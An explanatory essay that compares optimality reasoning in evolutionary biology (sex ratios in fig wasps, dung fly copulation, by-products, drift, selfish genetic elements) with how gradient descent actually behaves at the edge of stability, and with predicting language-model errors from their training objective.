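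Fisher's full sex-ratio argument is about the resources parents put into each sex. If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, parents should have half as many sons as daughters.

The argument treats each parent as if it wanted as many grandchildren as possible. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome isn't the best one for the group. The resulting equal sex ratio doesn't maximise the population's young, since 100 males and 300 females could often produce more than 200 of each.

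### When brothers compete

Fisher's argument assumes that a male competes for mates with males from the whole population. The biologist W. D. Hamilton asked in 1967 what happens when he competes mainly with his own brothers. Suppose n unrelated mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one place, their offspring mate there at random, and only the mated daughters leave. The best proportion of sons for each mother is then

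(n − 1) / 2n

This gives 25 per cent for two mothers and 40 per cent for five. As the number of mothers grows, it approaches 50 per cent, which is Fisher's result. For a single mother it gives zero, which biologists interpret as meaning just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

An example with two mothers who lay 20 eggs each shows why one can do better with fewer sons. Suppose the other lays 5 sons and 15 daughters. Each mother scores one point for each daughter that mates and one for each female her sons mate with.

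- A mother who also lays 5 sons and 15 daughters gets 15 points through her daughters. Her sons are half the males, so they win half the 30 matings, for a total of 30 points.
- A mother who lays 10 sons and 10 daughters gets 10 points through her daughters. Her sons win two-thirds of only 25 matings, for a total of about 26.7.
- A mother who lays 2 sons and 18 daughters gets 18 points through her daughters and about 9.4 through her sons, for a total of about 27.4.

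Hamilton called the best proportion "unbeatable", because it is best only when the other mothers use it too.

Wasps are convenient for testing the formula because a mother determines the sex of each egg by fertilising it or not. Fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, a system called haplodiploidy. This system changes the prediction slightly, because inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons. If she has mated with her brother, her daughters receive family genes from both parents, while her sons receive genes only from her. *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship* (Gardner and Hardy, 2020) derives both versions of the formula. If every group has n mothers, the correction multiplies Hamilton's result by (4n − 2)/(4n − 1), which lowers 25 per cent to 21.4 and 40 per cent to 37.9.

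### How well wasps fit the formula

Pollinating fig wasps live almost exactly as the formula assumes. One or a few mothers enter a fig, lay their eggs and usually die there. Their offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters fly away. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, compared the corrected formula with 36 data sets from 25 species. In nearly all the data sets, the proportion of sons rose with the number of mothers. On average, the proportion was 1.5 percentage points below the prediction with two mothers and 4.3 points below with three.

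These errors are small for such a simple formula, but they are systematic. The observed proportion was below the prediction in 16 of 24 species with two mothers and in 17 of 20 with three. Frank (1985), in *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II*, had already found that the proportions in fig wasps were consistently lower than earlier models predicted.

The fitness lost by missing the optimum suggests which parts of the prediction should be most accurate. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that in a moderately inbred population where all the other mothers lay 50 per cent sons, a mother who lays only 10 per cent sons has 80 per cent higher fitness. Laying exactly the best number of sons adds much less. If two mothers share a fig and each lays 210 eggs, the best number of sons for each is 45, but any number from 42 to 48 lowers fitness by at most about 0.1 per cent. Selection should therefore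 produce a strong bias towards daughters quickly, and an exact number of sons slowly if at all.

Averages can also make the fit look better than it is. *Nasonia vitripennis* is a small wasp with flightless males that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Shuker, Reece and colleagues (2004), in *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment*, let females from two strains lay eggs in groups of five. One strain laid 42.4 per cent sons and the other 30.4 per cent. The average, 36.4, is close to the predicted 37.9, but neither strain came that close. The theory predicts what each mother should do, so a good group average can't confirm it. The philosopher and biologist Steven Orzack has made this objection to many fig wasp studies.

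Shuker and colleagues tested a bolder prediction. A female who has mated with her brother is more closely related to her daughters than one who has mated with a stranger, so she should lay fewer sons. With five mothers, the predicted difference was about 50 percentage points. They found no difference, although their experiment could have detected one of 3.6 points. The females may be unable to recognise their brothers. Males would also gain if every female treated them as brothers, because a male wasp passes on his genes only through daughters.

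The formula does much worse with some other wasps. In *Goniozus nephantidis*, whose females usually lay alone, groups of sisters in the laboratory laid about 10 per cent sons and groups of unrelated females about 40 per cent. Gardner and Hardy found that the corrected formula predicted individual broods worse than guessing the average every time. A model in which females recognise their sisters did better, but it explained only 9 per cent of the variation and relied on assuming no inbreeding, which is unlikely for this wasp.

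The prediction fails even more clearly for *Sclerodermus harmandi*. In the 110 broods described in *Mutually beneficial host exploitation and ultra-biased sex ratios in quasisocial parasitoids*, only 3.2 per cent of the offspring were male, even though several mothers often shared a host. In *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023) propose that some mothers prevent others from producing sons. If one mother produces all the sons, brothers compete with one another, much as they would if she had been alone. The proposal preserves the general theory, but biologists can test it by identifying each son's mother.

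These predictions don't explain how a wasp adjusts the number of sons she lays. In *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation* (2018), Cook, Boulton and colleagues compared gene activity in the heads of *Nasonia* females that had laid eggs alone, in fives or in tens. The females in larger groups laid more sons, as expected, but none of the 13,599 genes showed a reliable difference in activity.

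### Five minutes too short

In the 1970s, the biologist Geoff Parker made a similar prediction about time. Male yellow dung flies wait for females at fresh cowpats. The longer a male copulates, the more of the female's eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and takes time he could spend finding another female. Parker measured how fertilisation increased with time, and found that searching for a female and guarding her while she laid took about two and a half hours. From these figures he calculated that a male would fertilise the most eggs per hour by copulating for 41 minutes; the flies he observed averaged 36.

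The original model calculated a single best time for a typical male, but many real flies did not resemble that male. In *Evolution of Phenotypic Optima and Copula Duration in Dungflies* (1994), Parker and Leigh Simmons calculated the best time separately for males of different sizes. Large males transfer sperm faster and get new females sooner, so they should stop copulating earlier, and they do.

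A precise as-if goal is most useful for revealing that something is missing from an explanation. Here only the number revealed it, because "Males try to fertilise many eggs" would have fitted 36 minutes, 41 minutes or an hour equally well.

### By-products

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that when one story about a trait's purpose fails, biologists tend to invent another instead of asking whether the trait has a purpose at all. They drew a comparison with St Mark's in Venice, where mosaics fill the tapering spaces between the arches under the dome. A dome on rounded arches leaves such spaces whether or not anyone decorates them, but the mosaics fit so well that the spaces seem made for them.

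Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that biologists can hardly show that a trait has no function without first testing the functions it might have. This is a reasonable way to begin, but it gives biologists no way to decide when to stop looking for a function. A better test is to look for a mechanism that would produce the trait whether or not it was useful, and then find conditions in which that mechanism and the proposed function predict different results.

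Fig wasps provide such a test, because mothers lay most of their sons first. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) killed mothers of five species with ether after an hour of laying. Between 66 and 70 per cent of the eggs laid by then were male, compared with 14 to 21 per cent over a full lifetime. They conclude that the proportion of sons rises in shared figs because crowding makes each mother lay fewer eggs, and the eggs she does not lay would mostly have been daughters.

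This rule can match Hamilton's formula very closely. The table compares the rule's results with the corrected formula for a moderately inbred population, assuming that each mother lays 15 sons and then only daughters, and that a fig has room for 150 eggs, which the mothers share equally.

| Mothers in the fig | Sons under the fixed rule | Sons predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | just enough |
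| 2 | 20% | 21% |
| 3 | 30% | 29% |
| 5 | 50% | 34% |
| 10 | 100% | 39% |

When two or three mothers share a fig, an observer could easily conclude that the wasps were counting their rivals, but with five or ten mothers the rule gives far too many sons. Greeff and Kjellberg report that real broods become mostly male when unnaturally many mothers share a fig, as the rule predicts and the formula does not. The as-if goal stops predicting behaviour outside its usual range, as it does for gradient descent on w² when the step is too large.

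But crowding can't be the whole explanation. In two species, researchers placed a fertile mother with a second female they had prevented from reproducing by cutting off her egg-laying organ or irradiating her. The fertile mother still produced more sons than a mother on her own. Some species therefore seem to combine a fixed order of laying with a response to other females. Selection may also have favoured the order because it gives nearly the right proportion of sons in ordinary figs, so the rise in sons could be both a mechanical effect of the order and the reason the order lasted.

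Another part of the same behaviour is more clearly a by-product. When a *Kradibia tentacularis* mother enters a second fig, she starts again with sons, as if to deal with new rivals. Greeff and Kjellberg describe an experiment in which researchers moved mothers of another species, which never enters a second fig in nature, into new figs. The results suggested that starting again with sons had not evolved to deal with new rivals.

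Extra sons may only be a sign that a mother is running low on sperm. Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues (2022), in *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios*, gave each of 12 mated *Nasonia* females six hosts in succession. The proportion of sons rose from host to host, and the females with the most offspring overall had the highest proportion of sons in their last brood. The most likely reason is that daughters require sperm and the supply was running low. A biologist who saw only the later broods might have mistaken the extra sons for a response to rivals.

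### Chance and local peaks

Some changes spread by chance rather than because of their effects. Peter Buri showed this in *Gene Frequency in Small Populations of Mutant Drosophila* (1956) with 107 small populations of fruit flies. In each population, one variant of an eye-colour gene started as half the copies, and Buri picked 8 males and 8 females at random to breed every generation. After 19 generations, the variant had disappeared from 30 populations and completely replaced the alternative in 28. These two groups differed only by luck, so it would be a mistake to ask what the variant was for in the 28 populations where it spread.

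Chance also limits how close selection can get to an optimum. As a rough rule, selection can reliably remove a variant from a population of N individuals only if the variant lowers fitness by more than 1/(2N). When two fig wasp mothers share a fig, proportions of sons within a band about one percentage point wide lower fitness by at most 0.01 per cent. Selection could reliably remove the less fit proportions in this band only in populations of more than about 5,000. Fig wasp populations are larger than that, but conditions vary so much from fig to fig that the optimum keeps changing.

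In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues measured a landscape large enough to examine Sewall Wright's worry about low peaks. They varied nine DNA letters in an *Escherichia coli* gene, which allows 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations. They tested more than 260,000 of these by measuring how well bacteria carrying each one grew in the presence of an antibiotic. The landscape had 514 peaks, which are combinations that no single-letter change would improve.

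Papkou and colleagues found that populations could reach the highest peaks by many routes on which every step raised fitness, despite the many lower peaks where they could get stuck. The two-dimensional picture is misleading here because each combination has 27 neighbours that differ by one letter, far more than the distinct directions open to a walker on a hillside. Many starting points led to several different peaks, so chance largely decided which one a population reached. "Selection climbs" was a fair guide to how fit the bacteria would become, but it poorly predicted which gene they would end up with. The result concerns three amino acids in one enzyme under constant conditions, and larger or changing landscapes may be harder to climb.

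### Genes that harm their carriers

The predictions about sex ratios treat the mother as having the goal. That works only while her genes all benefit from the same outcome, a condition Okasha calls unity of purpose. The t haplotype, a stretch of chromosome found in house mice, violates this condition. A male with one copy should pass it to half his offspring, but Lewontin and L. C. Dunn reported in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of a Polymorphism in the House Mouse* (1960) that such males pass it to about 95 per cent. Many versions kill embryos that inherit two copies, so when two carriers of the same lethal version mate, nearly half of their embryos (0.95 × 0.5) die. The t haplotype still spreads when it is rare, because carriers then seldom mate with each other.

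*Nasonia* has a more extreme example. Werren (1991), in *The paternal-sex-ratio chromosome of Nasonia*, describes an extra chromosome that enters the egg in sperm and destroys all the father's other chromosomes. The fertilised egg, which would have become a daughter, is left with its mother's set and the extra chromosome, and develops into a son. The extra chromosome benefits because males pass it on more reliably than females do. Beukeboom (1992), in *Population genetics of a parasitic chromosome*, reports that a different element in the same species, found outside the nucleus, has the opposite effect and causes nearly all-female families. Elements of this kind pass through eggs but not sperm, so sons cannot pass them on.

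Selection therefore favours at least three different proportions of sons in *Nasonia*. With five mothers, it favours about 38 per cent sons for the mother's ordinary genes, all sons for the extra chromosome, and almost none for the element outside the nucleus. Each is a sound prediction from how the genes in question are inherited, though at most one could be right if evolution had a goal for the wasp. In *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978), John Maynard Smith argued more generally that a test of an optimality model tests the biologist's assumptions about heredity, what the animal can do, and what counts as success, rather than whether nature optimises. The fig wasps' close fit is evidence that brothers compete for mates inside figs and that mothers can influence the sex of their eggs.

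## Measurements of whether training runs descend a slope

Biologists rarely see selection at every step, but a computer can record the loss throughout a training run. Researchers can therefore check how closely real runs resemble a ball or a walker going downhill. If they matched closely, the loss would fall at every step. The terrain alone would determine the path, and the step size would affect only how fast the run followed it. A run that entered a shallow valley would stay there, even if a deeper one lay nearby.

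Practitioners tend to stress the danger of stopping in the wrong place. Kellogg found the same four elements in textbooks, lectures and blog posts: a mountain landscape, a lone traveller, something like fog that hides the way, and a goal fixed in advance. In Pedro Domingos's popular book *The Master Algorithm*, the traveller is kidnapped, left blindfolded in the Himalayas, and must reach the top of Everest by feeling around with one foot. Kellogg observes that people use the story to explain a model's success as readily as its failure. A story that fits both can't explain much, but the three expectations above are definite enough to test.

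### How sharp a valley a step size allows

Whether the loss falls at every step depends on how sharply the ground curves. Take a single parameter w with loss ½Sw², where S is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The slope is Sw, so with step size η each update gives

new w = w − ηSw = (1 − ηS)w

With η = 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves w at each step. A curvature of 15 multiplies w by −0.5, so w jumps across the valley each time but still closes in on the bottom. At 20 the factor is −1 and w bounces between two points forever. At 25 it is −1.5, and every jump is longer than the last. The steps diverge once S exceeds 2/η, which here is 20. (The earlier example, w², has a curvature of 2, which is why it broke down at step sizes above 1.)

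A network's loss is more sharply curved in some directions than in others. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curvature of 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by −0.8 in the first direction and 0.91 in the second, so both distances shrink. With a step size of 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, so the run keeps approaching the bottom in the second direction while its swings in the first grow without limit.

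The largest curvature in any direction, which Cohen and colleagues call the sharpness, therefore sets the limit. A standard result, the descent lemma, guarantees that each step lowers the loss as long as the sharpness stays below 2/η. The natural assumption was that the sharpness stays below 2/η in successful training runs.

### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that training runs usually don't descend a slope. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training examples, so chance plays no part after the start. They first trained a small network on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With a step size of 2/600, the limit on sharpness was 600. The sharpness rose almost throughout training but never reached that limit.

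Cohen and colleagues then trained the same network with a step size of 0.01, and the sharpness reached the limit of 200. The parameters began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction, further each time, as in the quadratic example. After about 215 more steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. The loss then came down again, whereas on a true quadratic the run would have diverged. From then on, the loss often rose from one step to the next but fell over long stretches, and the sharpness hovered at 200 or just above. They named this regime the edge of stability.

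Their plots show the sharpness for a range of step sizes, with a dashed line at 2/η for each. Every curve that reaches its line flattens out there. They found the pattern in eleven small networks built from different components, in a Transformer (the design behind language models) trained on text, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. Others had noticed parts of it before. In 2018, Xing and colleagues described runs bouncing between "valley walls". The sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, a common loss for classification, it typically drops at the end of training.

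An engineer could avoid the edge by taking smaller steps, but training would then need many more of them. When Cohen and colleagues trained one of the image networks, a VGG, with steps that were in effect infinitely small, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying within the limit throughout would require a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a step size of 0.16 took 329. The researchers also tried a program that measured the sharpness at every step and set the step size small enough to make the loss fall each time. It did much worse than a fixed step size that often made the loss rise.

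The second expectation, that the terrain fixes the path, holds only for the first part of a run. For many of the networks, runs with different step sizes followed the same path at first. A run left this path when the sharpness reached the limit for its step size. The step size therefore affects where a run goes as well as how fast.

Engineers train language models on random batches, using an optimiser such as AdamW that scales the steps separately for each parameter. With random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a value that can be calculated from the step size, so Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, used a different test. At a given moment in training, they replaced the real loss with its local quadratic approximation, compensated for any downward curvature, and simulated further training on this approximation with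 various step sizes. If training is at the edge of stability, the simulation should remain stable at roughly the real step size and diverge at a slightly larger one. In one of their examples, it was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real step size and diverged at 1.2 times.

Cai and colleagues applied the test at more than 3,000 points in over 100 runs, on models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. Training was often at the edge, but runs left it when the step size dropped far enough, as it normally does late in training. Runs with small batches did not operate there after the early phase. Runs with a very large peak step size of 0.04 went well past the edge. The simulation blew up at about a tenth of their real step size, and they ended with a higher loss. The leading language models are far larger than these, so the results may not apply to them.

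### Why the run does not fly apart

Two parameters are enough to show what brings the sharpness back down. Let x be the position across a valley and y the position along it, and let the loss be

½yx² − 0.1y

This example simplifies one from *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026). The curvature across the valley is y, so the valley narrows as y grows. On the valley floor, where x = 0, the loss falls as y grows, so a run on the floor moves into the narrower part. Each update changes y by −η(½x² − 0.1).

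With η = 0.1, the limit is y = 20. Suppose a run has reached y = 21 and is slightly up one wall, at x = 1. The next step takes x to −1.1 and y to 20.96. The swings in x keep growing, which makes y fall faster. After ten steps, x swings out to 1.9, the loss has climbed from 8.4 to about 34, and y has just dropped below 20. The swings then start to shrink, and once x² is below 0.2, y begins to rise again.

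The rule has no special instruction for emergencies. High on the walls, the loss is lower where the valley is wider, so the ordinary slope points towards the wider part. (In this version the swings never die down. Berthier adds a term that damps them, as happens in real networks.)

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe the middle of the zigzag instead of the zigzag itself. Averaged over the swings, x cancels out but x² does not. This leaves a smooth path, the central flow, whose direction at each moment is

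−η × (slope of the loss + ½σ² × slope of the sharpness)

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Below the limit σ² is zero, and the path simply follows the slope of the loss. At the limit, σ² takes whatever value stops the sharpness from rising further. In the example, the loss on the floor has a slope of −0.1 in y and the sharpness has a slope of 1, so σ² must be 0.2, and y stays at 20. A real network has many other directions in which the loss can go on falling.

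The loss never rises along the central flow, which tracks the run's average position, though a single step of the real run can raise it. Cohen and colleagues call the loss a potential function, but in the terms used earlier it is a Lyapunov function, because at the edge of stability the flow no longer follows the loss's slope. The real run has a higher loss than the central flow because its swings keep it on the valley walls. In the example the difference averages ½ × 20 × 0.2 = 2. A jagged loss curve is therefore the sum of a smoothly falling loss and an extra amount caused by the swings.

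Even in the central flow, the path depends on the step size as well as the loss landscape. The step size sets both the speed and the highest sharpness the path may reach, so a larger step size makes the flow move faster and restricts it to a smaller part of the landscape.

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on several kinds of network. In one run, a Vision Transformer (an image network) reached its limit of 200 at around step 2,900. After that, the central flow stayed close to the real parameters, while the path that only follows the slope drifted away from them. The central flow also predicted the average size of the swings when the network swung in three directions at once. It is less accurate with very large step sizes and after large spikes in the loss. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training.

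### What the 2026 models add

The central flow assumes that the sharpness stops at 2/η, which is part of what needs explaining. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) derives this limit from three linked equations for the midpoint, direction and size of the swings. The size grows at a relative rate of S − 2/η, where S is the sharpness, so the swings shrink when S is below 2/η. The midpoint follows the average of the slopes at the two ends of a swing. On a Vision Transformer, these equations reproduced the first spikes in the loss and the sharpness overshooting 2/η before settling, both of which the central flow smooths away.

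*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two successive positions as the ends of a rod and follows its middle and its length. One of its examples is the loss ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴, a valley that curves less further from the bottom. If S = 21, Q = 1 and the step size η is 0.1, the quadratic part alone would make the run diverge. But at w = 1 the slope is 21 − 1 = 20, so the step takes w to exactly −1, and the next step takes it back. Runs that start nearby settle into the same bounce, so the swings stop growing without any outside restraint.

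Marion objects that rod flow fails to capture the start of the edge-of-stability regime. A later paper, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026), corrects this. It derives both rod flow and the central flow from one function of two successive positions, which is the sum of their losses minus the squared distance between them divided by 2η. In the corrected rod flow, the midpoint moves down this function while the size of the swing moves up it. The two-player game with f = xy had the same structure, and rod flow, like that game, generally has no potential function. This is odd because rod flow describes gradient descent, in which every step follows the slope of the loss.

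Berthier asks when the central flow would be exactly right. Suppose the slope of the valley floor is a small fraction ε of the slope of the walls. The run then has three separate timescales: it crosses the valley at every step, its sharpness rises and falls over roughly 1/√ε steps, and it moves along the floor over roughly 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001 these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. Berthier conjectures that gradient descent approaches the central flow as ε shrinks, and presents this as well supported but not proved. The conjecture also assumes that the sharpness stays within the limit in the long run, which is false for some artificially constructed losses.

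### Does gradient descent seek flat regions?

Many researchers say that gradient descent, especially with random batches, seeks flat regions, where sharpness is low. The claim matters to them because it is commonly believed that networks in flat regions do better on new examples.

Full-batch training gives little support to the literal claim that training seeks flatness. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with a step size of 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, where the sharpness is about 200, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at the new limit of 300. A process that sought flatness would not have moved to sharper regions as soon as the smaller step size allowed it.

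Cohen and colleagues instead describe gradient descent at the edge as "trying" to increase the sharpness while something restrains it. This goal fits their experiment, but it is not reliable either. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the sharpness rises only if it starts below the value at which it would settle and the step size allows the rise. A run that starts in a sharp enough place may therefore become flatter.

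"Keep the sharpness at or below 2/η" is a better as-if goal because it gives the right ceiling both before and after the step size was cut. It would have been false if the sharpness had kept rising well past 300. But the limit is a by-product of taking large steps on a curved loss surface. It isn't written into the loss, and it changes whenever an engineer changes the step size.

When batches are random, another effect determines which of several equally good solutions training reaches. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output equals the input. Any pair with ab = 1 gives the correct output. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the curvatures at such a pair add up to a² + b². This sum is 2 for a = b = 1 and 100.01 for a = 10 and b = 0.1, although both networks compute the same thing.

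*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves a larger version of this problem, with several layers, inputs and outputs, and random errors in the training labels. Its theory builds on earlier work suggesting that, among equally good solutions, training with random batches favours the one where the gradient varies least from batch to batch. This solution is the flattest only if the label errors are equally large for every output.

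For a two-layer network that has to copy two independent inputs to two outputs, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a total curvature of 8, the lowest possible, when the errors in both outputs have equal variance. The total rises to 9.5 if one output's errors have 9 times the variance of the other's, and to about 146 if they have 10,000 times the variance. Uneven errors also led to sharper solutions when Xu and colleagues trained other kinds of network, including transformers. The drift towards sharper solutions stopped when they switched from random batches to the full batch partway through a run.

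The exact result assumes very small steps and a network without the nonlinear parts that make networks useful, so it describes a different effect from the edge of stability. Large steps cap the sharpness, while random batches reduce the variation in the gradient. Neither process tracks flatness itself, so "seeks flat regions" describes them only while they happen to favour such regions.

### Valleys in many dimensions

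The remaining expectation is that training runs get stuck. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a ball dropped into a bowl-shaped landscape rolls to the bottom, but useful networks do not have bowl-shaped losses. According to *Model Merging* (2026), researchers long believed that the loss landscapes of such networks contain many poor local minima, valleys whose floors are well above the lowest one.

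A drawing in two dimensions makes this danger look greater than it is. A level spot is the bottom of a valley only if the ground curves upwards in every direction. If it curves up in some directions and down in others, the spot is a saddle, like a mountain pass, and there is still a way down. Suppose each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the rest. Then a quarter of level spots would be valley bottoms in two dimensions, but fewer than one in 10³⁰ would be in 100 dimensions.

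Coin tosses are a simplified model of real landscapes, but a more careful argument supports the same conclusion. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes early work that compared networks with spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet. The comparison suggested that in high dimensions saddles dominate and poor local minima become exponentially rare. A proof shows that deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse fully, have no poor local minima.

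In language models, too, Cai and colleagues always found some direction of downward curvature. After the early phase of training, it was at most a tenth as strong as the strongest upward curvature. This is only indirect evidence about saddles, since the models' parameters were still changing and a slope can curve downwards without being a saddle. But the usual drawing of a training run inside a rounded valley leaves out at least one direction that curves downwards.

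Two-dimensional pictures can also show separate valleys where there is only one. If the network from earlier with parameters a and b has loss ½(ab − 1)², the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss. On a map of a and b they lie in different valleys, because every route between them crosses a line where ab = 0 and the loss is ½.

Now add a second pair of parameters, c and d, that does the same job in parallel, so that the loss is ½(ab + cd − 1)². If c and d are both 0, the map of a and b looks exactly as before. But there is now a way round the ridge:

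- lower a and b from 1 to 0 while raising c and d from 0 to 1, keeping a = b, c = d and a² + c² = 1
- then take a and b on from 0 to −1 while c and d return to 0.

The loss is zero along the whole path, because ab + cd = a² + c² = 1. The two valleys are parts of a single valley, and the map shows a ridge between them because it leaves out c and d.

Researchers found something similar in real networks, most clearly in two papers from 2018. If one trains a network twice from different random starts, the loss usually rises along the straight line between the two results, but a curved path between them can keep it low throughout. The existence of such paths is called mode connectivity. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) describes the paths as low-loss tunnels and suggests that all the solutions training finds may belong to one connected region. *Deep Learning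 is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes that "local optima" is a misnomer for these solutions. The evidence comes from the networks people have tried, and *Model Merging* points out that no general theorem covers deep networks.

It is less clear why the paths exist. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) explains them partly by symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that don't change the loss. The path through c and d is similar, since the network computes the same function at every point along it. But *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that the networks along real connecting paths make different predictions on new examples. Symmetries that leave the whole network's behaviour unchanged can't explain those differences.

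Even when a low-loss path connects two solutions, training may not follow it. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that runs with random batches settle near one solution and rarely wander along these paths to others. It attributes this to curvature, which typically rises along a path away from either end. The random swings then push the run back towards the wider part of the valley, much as the swings in x pushed y down in the earlier example. A run can therefore be confined even where the ground is nearly level and no ridge blocks it.

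## Experiments predicting trained models from their training objective

Engineers study training runs mainly because they care about the resulting model. They rarely understand its parameters, but they know its training objective exactly because they wrote it. For this reason, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the objective to explain what a language model does. Biologists can't start there because they have to infer what past selection favoured from living things.

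### Predicting a language model's mistakes

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict where language models would go wrong from the problem the models were trained to solve, which is continuing a piece of text. They call this the teleological approach and compare it with a method from biology. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later, so it should have a better memory for places than the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried food. Tests of the two birds confirmed this.

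Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word of text from the Internet. McCoy and colleagues inferred from this that models should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks with a single right answer, where the answer's probability ought not to matter.

One of their tests used a cipher called rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when they were ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13 per cent when the words had been scrambled into an unlikely order. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97 per cent if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53 per cent if it was a scrambled one. Ku and colleagues cite a similar result for counting letters. GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was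 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

The reasoning behind the prediction uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of each possible output is proportional to

P(input given output) × P(output)

In one test, the coded message was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose that the model reads the cipher imperfectly, so that the coded letters seem 20 times as probable if the word is "owl" as if it is "own". Suppose also that "own" is 1,000 times as common as "owl" after those words. The odds are then 1,000 to 20, or 50 to 1, in favour of the wrong answer. If the model read the cipher perfectly, the coded letters would be impossible for "own", and it wouldn't matter how common the word was. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the model carries out this calculation, only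 that its task has this form.)

The objective alone doesn't yield the prediction, because a perfect predictor of text would decode the cipher correctly, including the word "owl". McCoy and colleagues also relied on facts about the architecture and the training data. Neural networks learn common things better than rare ones and seldom give any output a probability of exactly zero, and the training data determine which things are common.

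A sorting test shows how much the training data matter. GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order. Reverse alphabetical order comes up about 150 times less often in a large sample of web text. With lists of numbers, GPT-4 scored 82 per cent for ascending order and 80 per cent for descending order, which come up about equally often. Someone who knew only that the model predicts the next word would have no reason to expect a gap with words but not with numbers.

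Some of GPT-4's mistakes fit the account less well. When decoding another cipher, it once wrote "decryption" instead of the correct and far more common word "decision", apparently influenced by the topic of ciphers in its instructions. McCoy and colleagues also left out the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, because it is much shorter.

OpenAI's o1 model allowed a further test because OpenAI had also trained it, by reinforcement learning, to reason through problems before answering. If training objectives shape models, o1 should do better on puzzles like these but still show some effects of next-word prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show…*, found both. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It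 also wrote more hidden reasoning before giving improbable answers.

The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared in o1. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent, though the second task took far more reasoning. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tests had become too easy to reveal a difference. When they made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again did much better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order.

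Stronger models have appeared since, and they may get nearly all the original questions right. That would not refute the prediction, which is only that some questions are harder for language models than others. But researchers would have to keep finding harder questions to test it, or measure effort instead of accuracy.

### A loss function as an incentive

Economists often study goals by asking what behaviour an incentive rewards. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) treats a loss function as an incentive. Suppose doctors think missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer training a network to read chest X-rays might then multiply the loss on pneumonia cases by 99, or train the network with the ordinary loss and adjust its predictions afterwards to reflect the doctors' priorities.

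Autor and colleagues tried both methods and judged the results by the weighted loss, which should have favoured the network trained on it. Over five runs, the average weighted loss was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with adjustment afterwards. Adjusting afterwards also gave a lower average loss in their six other comparisons, on other chest conditions and photographs of everyday things. The improvement ranged from 1.4 per cent to 27 per cent. Adjusting afterwards made less difference to the final diagnoses, and on average made none for two of the chest conditions.

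Their explanation is that the network has two jobs, which are learning to tell images apart and choosing what probability to report. If the network has learned that an X-ray shows pneumonia with probability q, the weighted loss is lowest when it reports

99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q)

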